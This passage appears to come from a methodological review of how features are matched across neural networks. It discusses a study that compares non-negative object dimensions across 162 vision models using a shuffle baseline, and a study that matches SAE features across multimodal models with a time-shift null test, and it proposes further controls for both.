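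### Object dimensions across 162 vision models

Some recent work includes the null baseline in the score. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching thousands of features by reducing each model to 50 dimensions. The researchers gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they used the second-to-last layer to compute a table of similarities between the photographs, then factorised the table into 50 columns of non-negative numbers. Each column gives every photograph a weight, so one column might have high weights for animals and another for red things.

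Every column refers to the same photographs, so columns from different models are directly comparable. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the 50 columns of one model with the 50 of another, using the squared cosine as the measure of similarity. A column's universality is its average squared cosine with its partners in the 161 other models.

Non-negative columns need a baseline because their cosine is positive even when they are unrelated. If two columns contain independent weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, their squared cosine is about 0.56. If each has such weights for only 5% of the photographs and zeros elsewhere, it is about 0.001. Without a correction, dimensions with weights on many photographs would appear universal for that reason alone. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffle the photographs in the other model, which keeps the density of every column but breaks the match between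 the two models' photographs, and calibrate each score against the shuffled scores.

The calibrated scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Independent runs of the factorisation on a single model had a median agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of that ceiling. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same when cluttered scenes replaced the photographs (correlation 0.81). Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped photographs by object type.

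The shuffle does not show whether the models agree on anything finer than the kind of object in a photograph. The collection has 12 photographs for each of 1,854 kinds, and dimensions that followed these kinds more closely tended to be more universal (correlation 0.63). Shuffling photographs only within each kind would test for finer agreement.

Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to the floor, whereas untrained networks reach high scores on whole-layer measures. But an untrained network's score measures how often its dimensions recur in a set made up almost entirely of trained models, so two untrained networks of the same design might still share dimensions with each other.

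### A time-shift test for matched features

Zhang and colleagues matched SAE features across three multimodal models that process video, sound and text. They kept only the features that best followed the brain responses of people watching the same television series, which left 184 to 190 per model. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair these features by how strongly they correlated across 13,383 time points.

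The average correlation between matched features was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three pairs of models. Under the circular shifts described earlier, the largest value was about 0.04. The p-value of 1/12,045 implies about 10% fewer shifts than time points, so the test probably excluded the shortest shifts.

Searching for the best partners can't explain a result this far above the null. Matching about 185 unrelated features that fire regularly would give a correlation of roughly 0.03 over this many independent time points. Selecting features by the same brain responses doesn't directly explain the result either, because two features that each correlate at 0.4 with the same signal and are otherwise unrelated would correlate with each other at only 0.16.

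However, the result covers only the selected features, which are the most likely to follow obvious events in the programme, such as someone starting to speak. Any model that receives the soundtrack, perhaps even one with random weights, could have a feature for speech. Training SAEs on untrained copies of the three models and repeating the selection and matching would show how much of the 0.5 depends on what the models learned.
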